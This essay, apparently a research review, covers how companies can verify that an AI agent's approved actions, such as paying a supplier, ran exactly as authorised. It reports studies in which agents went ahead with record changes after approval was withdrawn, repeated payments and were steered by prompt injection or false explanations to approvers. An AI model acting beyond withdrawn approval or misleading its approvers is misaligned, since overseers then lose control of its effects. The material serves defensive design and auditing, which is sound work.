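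The agent's written reasoning can still affect what it does next. When Kim and colleagues' system detects an attack, it removes the malicious instruction and the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it. When the researchers left the reasoning in place, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The effect is small, but it suggests that an attacker's instruction can continue to influence the agent through its written reasoning after the original text is removed.

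An auditor can therefore test the reasoning too, by changing or removing it and rerunning the agent. The reasoning can also suggest other things to test. If the agent wrote that it was paying because of an urgent email, the auditor has good reason to look for that email and repeat the run without it. A statement that it was paying because of the approval is less useful, because an agent that had followed the email could have written the same sentence.

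## Whether the parameters that were evaluated are the ones that were sent

Even if the agent pays Hald because the manager approved it, the money can go to the wrong account. The policy checker reads one copy of the payment details and the dispatcher sends another, so the checker may evaluate a payment to account 17 while the dispatcher asks the bank to pay account 52. The four-line log would look the same whether or not the two copies matched.

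Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. A program checks something, then relies on that check after the thing has changed. In an agent system, the parameters sent may differ from those checked if other software rewrites the call, a paused run reloads its parameters from storage when it resumes, or the model writes the call out again with a different value. If the manager withdraws approval in the meantime, that is a separate problem, because it changes the authority for the payment and not its parameters.

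Some approval tools leave room for such changes because they tie an approval to the tool the agent uses and not to the literal command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents involve people in decisions, lists ChatGPT Actions and the approval function of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, among them. An approval for "pay invoice" fits either account. The log of *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for agents, is more informative because each entry contains the call as evaluated, the verdict and the time. But it has no separate field for the call as sent, so an auditor has to assume that the two were the same.

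### Tying the approval to one exact action

The usual remedy has six steps.

1. **Resolve references.** Software replaces "account on file" with the actual account number.
2. **Write the action in one canonical form.** Fixed rules ensure that the same action always produces the same bytes.
3. **Compute the digest** of those bytes.
4. **Tie the approval to the digest.** The approval record contains the digest, preferably under the approver's signature.
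5. **Rebuild the form at dispatch.** The dispatcher writes the request it is about to send in the same canonical form and computes a second digest.
6. **Compare the two digests.** If they differ, the dispatcher refuses to send the request.

If the log keeps both digests and they match, the auditor has good evidence that the approved parameters were sent to the bank. This depends on the dispatcher computing the second digest from the actual request. A faulty dispatcher that copied the first digest into the second field would always produce a match.

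Other designs store the approved call and send the stored copy. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the tool's name, the parameters and the resolved references when it asks for approval, and later resumes from this copy. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorisation rules, lets a reviewer approve one specific call and rejects any call that doesn't match. One version of its software compares digests, which assumes that no two actions have the same digest, but the deployed version compares the actions themselves.

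*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a different approach for coding agents, in which the system runs the command first and gives a language model a report of the observed effects. If the model approves, the system keeps the result, so nobody has to send the command again with parameters that might differ. This wouldn't work for the Hald payment, because the money would have left before anyone approved it.

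### Two requests for the same payment

Agents often send requests in JSON, a text format for structured data. These two requests, with invented account numbers, ask for the same payment:

```
{"payee": "Hald Ltd", "amount": 4800.00, "account": "30090017"}
{"account":"30090017","amount":4800,"payee":"Hald Ltd"}
```

Their digests differ because the two requests have different field order, spacing and amount format. A dispatcher that compared these digests would block a payment the manager had approved. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) sets out rules that remove such differences. Software that follows them deletes the spaces between items, sorts the field names and writes each number in one way, so both requests become the second line. If the account number changes to 30090052, the digest still changes.

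Differences in number formatting can give the same parameters different digests. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers in Python's format. A checker written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. This mismatch blocks a valid action, which is inconvenient but safe.

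The opposite error would let a changed action through. The canonical rules treat numbers as floating-point values, which have limited precision. If a recorder stored the account number 9007199254740993 as a number, it would become 9007199254740992, and payments to those two accounts would share a digest. Rundgren and colleagues therefore recommend storing long numbers as text, and they expect applications to avoid floating-point values for money. But the rules don't reformat text, so "4800.00" and "4800" remain different, and the company must choose one format for amounts. Some programs also alter text as they read it. In one of the specification's examples, "055" becomes "55", a change that would corrupt an account number starting with a zero.

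### The same bytes and a different account

Identical bytes can also lead to different effects. Suppose the company skips the step of resolving references and the manager's approval covers this request:

```
{"account":"on file","amount":4800,"payee":"Hald Ltd"}
```

Somebody then changes the supplier file from account 17 to account 52. The request still refers to the account "on file", so the dispatcher rebuilds it, finds the same digest and sends the money to account 52.

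Resolving the reference before computing the digest prevents this, but the stored account number can become outdated. If Hald has moved to another bank since the approval, the company pays the old account. It is safer to look up the account again at dispatch and ask for a new approval if it has changed. Santos-Grueiro's gate similarly uses a trusted snapshot of the target system to confirm what the names in an action refer to. In *Agenra*, a message may go only to the recipient that a designated lookup service currently returns, and the system can't reuse a result that has become invalid.

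### How often agents rely on outdated checks

The same kind of gap can occur between two steps of an agent's own work. The agent might read Hald's account number from the supplier file, and somebody might change the file before the agent prepares the payment. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, to study such cases. They kept the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that involve at least two tool calls and no planted instructions. They reviewed these by hand and judged that in 56 of them, a later call relied on an earlier reading that could have become false.

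They then tested three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences supplied with the benchmark, but only 14% of those the agent planned itself. Merging two calls into one operation worked best and cut the average time between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of 66 runs to five. That difference is too small to establish a reliable improvement. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which make up 83% of the tasks. The figure may include only the flaws that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight. The benchmark doesn't cover the time between approval and dispatch, which may be hours if a manager is slow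 to respond.

Little other research has measured these gaps. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found two on the subject. The second reports that the problem is common across ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. Rashidi blames a wider habit of checking something once and trusting it from then on, which also affects permissions and installed plug-ins. Rashidi also describes a flaw, since fixed, that let the coding agent Claude Code run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project.

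### A second comparison as the request leaves

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) addresses changes to an action after its approval in agents that operate a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form rather than from the button's label or the model's description. It shows these details on a card in a part of the browser that the web page cannot alter. When the request leaves, the code stops the action if the recipient or amount differs from what was approved.

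The researchers ran 293 trials with five models on up to 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. The attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without confirmation, in 72% with a confirmation that repeated the page's own label, and in none with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without confirmation. In one scenario the page changed the recipient after approval, and the comparison at dispatch stopped the payment.

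These figures partly reflect how the researchers simulated the user, with a program that accepted any harmless-looking label but refused every action the card marked as high risk. The trials therefore show that the card displayed the relevant facts, not how often people would notice them. The researchers leave a systematic test of changing pages to future work. They also say that the code disregards formatting by comparing the digits of an amount. If that means it ignores the decimal point, it would treat 48.00 and 4800 as equal.

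The card's log would solve only part of the original problem for an auditor. A sample entry contains the details read before approval, the user's decision and whether the action ran, but no second copy of the details as sent, so the auditor would have to trust that the two sets of details were compared.

### What an approval pause guarantees in ten runtimes

A runtime is the software that runs an agent's steps and carries out its tool calls. Many runtimes can pause for approval, and Kodathala and colleagues asked which safeguards such a pause provides. They tested nine runtimes in isolation, replacing the language model with a stand-in so that the model's choices could not affect the results. For a tenth, OpenClaw, they read the code. The table gives their findings for the nine they tested. It counts approval mechanisms rather than runtimes, because some runtimes have two and others lack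 the feature in question.

| Safeguard | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime executes the parameters that were approved | 3 yes, 1 partly, 4 no | Tests |
| One approval permits only one execution | 2 yes, 5 partly | Tests |
| The runtime limits the number of approval requests | None of 7 | Tests |
| The runtime itself produces a trustworthy display of the action | Left to the developer | Reading of code and documentation |
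| An outsider can verify a signed record of the approval | None | Reading of code and documentation |

For the first safeguard, the researchers checked whether anyone able to resume a paused run, or to edit its stored state, could change what the runtime executed. They did not count it as a failure if an approver edited the parameters before approving. OpenAI's Agents SDK passed, as did one mechanism in AutoGen and the Python software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Google's toolkit rejected all five mismatched confirmations but remained vulnerable to changes in its stored sessions. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one mechanism in CrewAI failed, although they rated CrewAI's gap as minor.

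How much an auditor can learn from a call number in a log depends on whether the parameters can change after they are evaluated. OpenAI's toolkit ties each call number to one canonical set of parameters, so the number identifies an exact payment if the company has kept those parameters. LangGraph executes whatever parameters are in storage when the run resumes, so an approved call's number doesn't establish which parameters the runtime sent.

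An auditor also can't assume that an update has fixed the problem. An earlier report found changes after approval in Agno up to version 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found the same weakness in versions 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest they tested.

The results apply to each runtime's standard approval feature. A developer can close several of the gaps, for example by letting only a trusted service resume paused runs. The researchers built a competing approval gateway, so an independent replication would be valuable. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are widely used but proprietary.

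The researchers' gateway shows the user a card built from the canonical call, has the user's phone sign its digest, and executes only the stored call. In scripted tests, when the approval covered only a run or session, changed parameters got through every time, but they never did when it was tied to the exact action. They expected this, because an approval that isn't tied to a specific action can't rule out a different one.

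### What the approver saw

A matching digest doesn't prove that the manager knew what the approval covered. The MCP software passed the test for executing the approved parameters, but in a second test, payments of 10 and 10,000 produced identical approval requests. The protocol directs sensitive requests to a different mode, which that second test did not cover. Two payees can also look the same on a sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, because the card displays a name that the merchant chooses, while the approval is tied to the payee's identifier.

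European payment rules already deal with part of this problem by requiring that the code a customer uses to authorise a remote payment be linked to the amount and the payee, and that the customer see both. Kodathala and colleagues extend the idea to every parameter of an agent's action. They used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that their gateway executes only what the person approved. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, that the card matches what the phone signs, and that the agent cannot register its own device as the approver's. If the person reads only the agent's explanation, the signature still covers the real payment, but the person may have believed the payment was for something else.

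In tests with false explanations, using 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the approver was a program that compared the displayed action with the task. When it was shown only the agent's description, 54% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% when it was shown the trusted card. Another simulated approver was set to accept the agent's words whenever they were on screen. For that approver, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the agent's explanation from it, which cut the success rate from 54% to 5%.

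Fifteen language models also acted as approvers in the tests, since some deployed agents already rely on a model for this. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw the description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of those refusals, and without them the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part in any of these tests, so we don't know how often a finance manager would spot a wrong account number.

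To assess an approval later, an auditor needs to know what was on the screen. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for recording approvals in an agent's workflow, warns that a log may preserve the outcome of an approval without the evidence the approver reviewed. It notes that some approval gates for software changes tie the approval to the proposed change but not to a fixed copy of that evidence. For the Hald payment, the company could store the card and the invoice shown to the manager, with a digest of both in the approval record. The auditor could then check whether account 17 was on the screen, though not whether the manager read it.

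### Exact approvals, ranges and batches

If an approval covers exact parameters, even a small correction requires a new one. A late fee of 12 euros, for example, would send the Hald payment back to the manager. Some tools let the approver edit the parameters first, so the digest has to cover the edited version. Frequent requests can also tire people. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%. The researchers had to assume how quickly people tire, and the ranking of these policies changed with that assumption.

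The manager could instead approve any payment of up to 5,000 euros to Hald's account this month. The approval's digest would then cover the limits, and the auditor would have to check that the payment fell within them. The auditor can't tell from two digests whether one amount is smaller than another, so the company must keep both the limits and the actual parameters in readable form.

In the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, such approvals let the amount vary up to a cap and some text vary within a length limit, but the account cannot change. Each approval also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. When an attacker tried to redirect a later action to a new recipient, these approvals reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive simulated approver. With a careless one, they raised it from 30% to 70%, because a single click also approved later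 actions.

A batch approval keeps the parameters exact but covers many payments. The manager might approve a list of 40 bills, with one digest for the whole list. Canonical JSON preserves list order, so the same 40 bills in another order would have a different digest unless the company sorted them first. With a Merkle tree, an auditor could check the Hald bill against the approved batch without the other 39 bills. But a manager who approves 40 bills at once may examine each less closely.

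Harmless actions approved one at a time can add up to a harmful result. In the gateway tests, an agent could always split a large payment into parts too small to require approval, unless the system also limited the total. The manager might also approve a routine change to Hald's entry in the supplier file and, a week later, a payment of 4,800 euros to the account in that file. Both digests would match, but the manager might never realise that the two approvals together sent the money to a new account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to an exact action and also shows the approver what that action would complete in combination with earlier ones.

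## Whether the permit was used up before the effect

A payment request with exactly the approved parameters can still go out twice if its permit remains valid after the bank has paid. Comparing digests doesn't prevent this, because both requests match the approval. A payment permit must therefore work only once and become invalid by the time the payment takes effect.

Agents often have reason to send a request again, for example after a timeout, a crash, a new plan or a handoff to another agent. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran three families of language models through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain. They report that the agents frequently made an equivalent call again.

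Single-use permits can still allow a double payment if the system issues a new permit for the same approval. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms one transfer of 500 dollars. The transfer succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent repeats its request, and an issuer that tracks only used permits creates a new one. The user pays 1,000 dollars after one confirmation, although each permit worked only once. The researchers' system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the action, the confirmation and how many times the action may run. A repeated request returns the existing record, not a new permit. An auditor who reads "permit used" in a log therefore also needs to know whether the company issued other permits for the same approval.

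### A failure between two steps

The dispatcher has to mark the Hald permit as used and send the payment. Whichever it does first, it can fail before doing the other.

| When the dispatcher fails | If it marks the permit first | If it pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Before both steps | Nothing paid, permit still valid | Nothing paid, permit still valid |
| Between the steps | Nothing paid, permit gone | 4,800 euros paid, permit still valid; a retry brings the total to 9,600 |
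| After both steps | 4,800 euros paid, permit gone | 4,800 euros paid, permit gone |

If the dispatcher marks the permit as used before paying, a restart between the two steps can leave Hald unpaid until the manager approves the bill again. If it pays first, the restart can cost the company another 4,800 euros, because the dispatcher then finds a valid permit and no record that the permit was used.

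The same loss can occur without a crash. Two copies of the dispatcher may both look up the permit, find it unused and send the payment. Checking the permit and marking it as used must therefore be one indivisible operation, so that only one of two simultaneous attempts succeeds. When Li and colleagues removed the step that uses up approvals from their system, repeated requests produced 12 unauthorised effects in 120 cases, compared with none in the complete version.

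A log written afterwards can hide which order the dispatcher followed. Suppose it waits for the bank's reply and then writes these lines:

```
41  PERMIT USED    permit 81
42  REQUEST SENT   EUR 4,800 to account ending 17
43  REPLY          success
```

If nothing fails, both designs can produce this log. Chaining the entries would prove that nobody rearranged the lines later, but the dispatcher could have written line 41 first even if it had marked the permit last. By Wang's criterion, the log can't show whether the permit was used up before the bank paid. The company may learn that it has the dangerous design only when a crash at the wrong moment causes a double payment.

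### Two sound constructions

An operation's linearization point is the instant when all of its changes take effect together. Before then, no other part of the system can observe any of them. If marking the permit as used and making the payment share one linearization point, a crash cannot leave one done without the other.

Zhu and Wang (2026) base the design in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* on this idea. The paper is mainly about what an agent may do with resources it obtains during a task, such as cloud machines and credentials, but the last stage of the design covers any protected action. Zhu and Wang accept two constructions.

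- **One transaction.** A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. Here a single transaction verifies the permit, marks it as used and makes the effect final. If the bank kept permits and account balances in one database, a crash would leave either a valid permit and no payment, or a used permit and one payment.
- **Redemption by the recipient.** The dispatcher sends the permit with the request, and the bank redeems it in one indivisible step before paying. The payment must be idempotent, which means that repeating it changes nothing. If the bank fails after redeeming the permit, it can run the same payment again without moving the money twice.

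A policy checker that approves a payment and then calls a dispatcher with no permit check of its own meets neither standard.

Zhu and Wang's commit algorithm applies these requirements step by step. Suppose the agent has access to a payment service and needs to use it to pay Hald's bill. The agent holds only a reference to the service. A component called the broker holds the credentials and controls how the service is used.

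1. The broker looks up the reference and confirms that the authority behind it is still current.
2. It writes the payment in a standard form, including the recipient and purpose, and checks that the agent's authority covers it.
3. It issues a single-use permit for that payment under the current rules. Nobody may treat this permit as an instruction to pay.
4. It opens a transaction and looks up the reference, the authority and the rules again.
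5. It stops if anything differs from what the permit states, or if the permit has expired.
6. It stops if the list of used permits already has an entry for this payment.
7. In one step, it adds that entry, stores a receipt and makes the payment final.

The entry in the list identifies the payment, not the permit, so if a new permit is issued for the same payment, the list already has an entry for it. This prevents the double transfer in Xu and colleagues' example. But the entry is also specific to one version of the policy, so a company would have to make sure that a retry after a policy update can't count as a new payment. If the system fails after step 7 but before the agent gets the receipt, recovery returns the stored receipt without paying again.

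Zhu and Wang prove that every effect accepted in this way had current authority at its linearization point, assuming that all protected effects go through the broker and that the stored records are authentic. Their reference version only records a receipt and performs no external action. In a separate test with Docker, a program that runs software in isolation, both legitimate cases completed, and none of the 16 unsafe cases added an unauthorised request to start a program. These tests support the logic of the checks, but the final step has not been tested with a real payment.

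### Approvals that lapse before the effect

An unused permit may no longer be valid if the manager withdrew the approval or the permit expired while the request waited in a queue. A checker that reads the approval only once can't reliably distinguish these cases from one in which the approval still stood. The argument is the same as Wang's, which *Cordon* applies to the decision to commit.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, OpenClaw could run a queued action after the company had tightened the policy. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent executed. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common such flaws are across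 products.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. A system may make an effect final only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact effect at that moment. For the Hald payment, a company might require five things of a justification:

- The manager has not withdrawn the approval.
- The bill is still the version that the manager approved.
- Any earlier step, such as comparing the bill with the order, is complete.
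- The request matches the approved payment.
- Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent.

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose the manager approved the payment based on Hald's original bill, and Hald then sent a corrected bill for the same amount. A director approved the payment based on the corrected bill but later withdrew that approval. A checker that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval based on the current bill would find both. But the live approval is the manager's, which was based on the old bill, so the payment has no valid justification. If the director had not withdrawn, that approval alone would have been enough, even though the manager's was out of date.

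Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, collects signed statements from whoever controls each fact and picks one complete justification. The component that makes the effect final must validate that justification again in the same indivisible step as the effect. If approvals and the affected data belong to different services, no single service can check both at once. So the approval service issues a reservation, a short-lived single-use permit for the exact effect, and the other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

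The rule makes an approval single-use only if the company declares that carrying out the action uses up the original approval. Without that declaration, one live approval could support two reservations, each usable once, and Hald might again be paid twice.

A reservation can also remain valid after approval is withdrawn. If it lasts *τ*, and each service's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the effect can occur up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issued the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the bank might pay Hald almost eleven seconds after the manager withdrew approval. Shorter reservations reduce this risk but fail more often. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers shared one client program, and almost none finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own program and changed different records, more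 than 95% did.

### Five models after a silent change

Careful agents might avoid the problem by noticing that their approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that changed records on local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the party controlling a relevant fact changed it, for example by withdrawing the approval or updating the record. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised effect when nothing else stopped it.

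| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The test's design also explains part of the "no signal" column, since an agent without a status tool could not discover a withdrawn approval. But the agents could have found 14 of the 36 changes with their reading tools, and they still often went ahead. Sonnet did so in nine of those 14 cases and Gemma in 13.

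The status tool helped mainly when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Qwen never did. A model that always checks still can't detect a withdrawal that comes after its last check. The results therefore support putting the final check in the service that carries out the action, although the 18 tasks were artificial and each ran only once per condition.

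In a further test, the approval was withdrawn after a check had passed, with the approval and the record held in separate services. CommitGate with a reservation stopped the change in all 15 runs. Four other arrangements let it through every time, including two that reread the approval shortly before the change. The models only copied out a prepared request, so the outcome depended on the arrangement, not the model.

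### The proofs and the delay

Santos-Grueiro checked the theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. One theorem shows that every effect in the list of commits had a complete and current justification when it became final, even if approvals were withdrawn or records changed between commits. It assumes that no write bypasses the protected component and that each check and its effect happen as one indivisible step. To show that the approval was also given for the current version of the record, the proof needs honest issuers and a unique identifier for each justification. Another theorem shows that a reservation works only for its exact effect and that the service denies every later attempt to use it.

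These proofs apply to a model of the system in which the list of used reservations only grows. They don't cover crash recovery or show that the actual Python services behave like the model. If a crash erased the entry for Hald's reservation before the reservation expired, the bank might accept it again without contradicting any of the theorems.

CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for admitting an action, averaged over repeated runs. The comparison system used up reservations in the same way, so the added time covers only handling signed statements and choosing a justification. The whole process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, most of which was spent issuing and using up the reservation.

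### Rerunning outdated work or protecting what the agent read

In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) treats everything an agent produces as a proposal. The agent declares which rules and facts the proposal depends on and which versions of the model, tools and checking software produced it. A central service compares this list with the current state. If a relevant item has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from current information. If everything is current and the proposal passes a further check, a single transaction records the decision, reserves the effect's identity and queues the request for sending.

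In a test with invented suppliers, Salas changed a tax rule after the first round of work. All three runs repeated the tax check and kept the legal review, which the change didn't affect. The method depends on complete declarations. If the agent read the supplier file but the declaration leaves it out, the service can't detect changes to it.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, propose a stricter standard called cognitive serializability. A database is serializable when overlapping transactions give the same result as if they had run one after another. Cognitive serializability also requires every value shown to the agent to be unchanged at the single logical moment when the effect takes its place in that order. Trusted software therefore records those values itself, and the system prevents them from changing until the effect is safely stored. A weaker version allows some values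 to change if the effect still passes a joint check against current values and policy.

Suppose the agent making the Hald payment had read the supplier's telephone number and somebody then corrected the number. He and Yu's strict version would block the payment. Their weaker version could allow it, and so could Salas's service if the payment didn't depend on the number. CommitGate would ignore the number unless the company's policy listed it. The strict version gives an auditor the most information about what the agent knew, but it stops payments over changes that don't matter.

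| Design | What must be current | What happens after a relevant change | Latest withdrawal that stops the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitGate with a reservation | One complete justification | The system refuses the effect | Before the approval service issues the reservation |
| Salas | Declared rules, facts and software versions | The agent repeats the affected work | Before the central service admits the proposal |
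| He and Yu, strict version | Every value shown to the agent | The system aborts the effect | Before the system secures the approval against change |

The last column matters if an auditor asks whether the approval was valid "at the time of payment". In Salas's design, a withdrawal after admission doesn't undo the decision, so the bank may pay after the company has recorded the approval as withdrawn. The company should state in advance when the approval must be valid.

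He and Yu tested a prototype on 28 sequences of events, some with deliberately introduced conflicts. It prevented every conflict and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. That figure is not comparable with CommitGate's 0.63 milliseconds because the systems did different work and used different baselines.

### Systems that can't join the transaction

A company can't update its own permit list and its bank's accounts in one transaction, and Xu and colleagues accept that this limit generally applies to external tools. CapLease therefore adds a "prepared" state between "issued" and "committed". It records this state before the request is sent and attaches a fixed key to the request. If the dispatcher then crashes, the permit isn't lost. The dispatcher can repeat the request with the same key, and a bank that recognises the key pays only once.

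Salas's queue serves a similar purpose. It records the decision and the queued request together, so a restarted program can find and send any request that is still waiting. Li and colleagues also reserve a key when they use up the approval. In their system, the recipient makes a final authority check, so a late withdrawal of authority would stop the Hald payment if the bank were willing to consult the company's records. Zhu and Wang exclude any recipient that supports neither of their constructions.

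All of these designs need some cooperation from the recipient. If the bank can't recognise a repeated request, Xu and colleagues' design can still limit how often the company releases a payment, but it can't guarantee that only one payment takes effect. The company then has to choose between risking a missed action and risking a repeated one. For payments, it is safer to use up the permit first, because the company can pay a missed bill the next day but would have to ask Hald to return a duplicate. For an order to shut down a faulty machine, acting first may be better, since a second order does no harm.

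### What would show an outsider that the permit went first

An outsider needs a record that could not exist if the payment had gone ahead under a permit that stayed valid. Zhu and Wang's receipt comes close, because the receipt, the used-permit entry and the effect all become final in one step. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives a more general condition, which is that a log is complete by construction if no action can take effect before its entry is committed. Telling an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because it could act without logging.

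An auditor must use sequence numbers from the system that makes the effect final to establish that the permit was used up first. If the bank redeems the permit as entry 40,232 and makes the payment as entry 40,233 in the same series, the redemption came first. If the bank makes both changes in one transaction, a single entry can record them. Lines 41 and 42 of the company's log show only the order in which its dispatcher wrote them. An auditor also cannot determine order by comparing the company's entry 118 with the bank's entry 40,233, because the two systems number their entries independently.

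Two separate series can still establish the order if one contains evidence from the other. Suppose the company's permit service signs a statement that permit 81 is used up, the dispatcher sends it to the bank, and the bank stores the statement's digest with the payment. The statement must have existed before the bank recorded the payment, but the auditor would still have to trust that the permit service marked the permit as used up before signing. To rule out a second use, the auditor would also need every entry the bank made for that permit.

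The company's numbers can be consistent and still leave out payments. In another of Salas's tests, 18 effects went through the central service and eight bypassed it using direct credentials. The service's own ledger showed no sign of those eight. Comparing the ledger with the receiving system's journal found all of them within about 130 milliseconds, but Salas had set up the test so that this journal was complete.

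## Whether the external system carried out the action

A used permit and two matching digests show what the company released, but not whether Hald received the 4,800 euros, which depends on the bank. The last line of the Hald log records "success", but that could refer to any of several stages.

| Stage | What it means for the Hald payment | Who observes it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The request left the dispatcher | The company |
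| Received | The whole request reached the bank | The bank |
| Accepted | The bank checked the request and agreed to process it | The bank |
| Committed | The bank made the transfer final | The bank, and Hald's bank if that is a different one |
| Still in force | Nobody has returned or reversed the transfer | The banks, but only up to the moment they look |

The company directly observes only the first stage and learns about the others from messages and statements. Those messages often distinguish the stages. In HTTP, the protocol that carries most web requests, status code 202 means that a server has accepted a request for processing but has not finished it. ISO 20022, a message standard that many banks use, has separate codes for a payment that is still being settled and one that has been settled. If the dispatcher writes "success" for both, the auditor can't tell which code the bank sent,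 so the log should keep the bank's own code.

Even a completed action may have had the wrong result. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a proposal for checking agents' engineering work, separates four questions: whether an action is allowed, whether it ran, whether anyone observed the outcome, and whether the outcome is acceptable.

### A timeout fits three histories

Suppose the dispatcher receives no reply from the bank and stops waiting after 30 seconds. Three different sequences of events could have produced the same company log, and the obvious responses would have different results in each case.

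| What happened | If the company sends a new payment | If the company assumes that nothing happened |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the request | Hald receives 4,800 euros | The books correctly show an unpaid bill |
| The bank paid, but the network lost the reply | Hald receives 9,600 euros | The books show a paid bill as unpaid |
| The request is still waiting at the bank | Hald receives 9,600 euros once the bank processes both | The books show an unpaid bill, which the bank then pays |

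By Wang's criterion, the company's log can't show whether the bank paid. Guessing whether it did is also risky. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a remote service that carried out a request but whose reply was lost. A program that sent the request again duplicated the effect in all 20 runs. So did a program that first checked the request against a list of permitted calls, because the repeated call was also permitted.

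### Why more messages don't remove the doubt

The bank could ask the company to confirm that it had received the reply, and the company could ask the bank to acknowledge that confirmation. The two generals problem shows why no number of confirmations can make both sides certain. Two generals on opposite sides of a valley will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy in the valley may capture. The first general proposes to attack at dawn but won't move without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second general confirms, but can't know whether the confirmation arrived.

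No exchange of messages solves this. Suppose one did, so that the generals always acted alike. Among the runs in which both attack, take the one with the fewest delivered messages, and let the enemy capture the last messenger who got through. The general who sent that messenger notices no difference and still attacks, so the other general must attack too, without the message. Both then attack in a run with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of run. The contradiction is avoided only if the chosen run has no delivered messages, which means both generals attack without having heard from each other.

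The company and the bank have an easier task than the generals because they don't have to act together. The bank can pay without knowing whether the company will hear about it. The two generals problem rules out a guarantee that by some fixed time both sides will know the outcome and know that the other side knows it. The company can still find out later whether the bank paid, if the bank keeps its records and some message eventually gets through.

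### Keys, queries and reconciliation

Payment software usually prevents a repeated request from causing a second payment by using an idempotency key, which identifies one intended payment. CapLease similarly attaches a fixed key to a request.

1. The dispatcher chooses a key for the Hald payment and saves it before sending anything.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. The bank stores the key in the same indivisible step as the transfer.
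4. If no reply arrives, the dispatcher sends the same request with the same key.
5. If the bank doesn't recognise the key, it pays. If it does, it returns the stored result or reports that the payment is pending.

Hald then receives 4,800 euros exactly once in all three histories. The method fails if a restarted dispatcher chooses a new key, or if the bank deletes keys after a day and the company retries on the second day.

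The key also has to carry over when the agent switches interfaces. If a request to a bank's API times out, for example, the agent might fill in the payment form on the bank's website instead. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for agents that can reach the same effect through a screen, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP server. The system lists every route to each protected effect and translates each request into one standard description, so the same payment gets the same policy decision on every route. The permit, called a ticket, works on only one route because another route may fill in different default values. If the agent presents the ticket on another route, the system cancels it and the agent must request a new one.

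The idempotency key stays the same on every route because the system computes it from the task and request identifiers. Once a payment has gone through on one route, a new ticket for another route can't produce a second payment. Zhu and Wang tested this once for each of 12 kinds of effect, and only the original effect occurred each time. They also ran 1,732 scenarios through each of two versions of the software, and all ended as specified. By their calculation, a guard on a single interface would have classified 33.3% of the scenarios correctly. A shared policy that did not tie tickets to the route, the current state and earlier actions would have classified 83.1% correctly.

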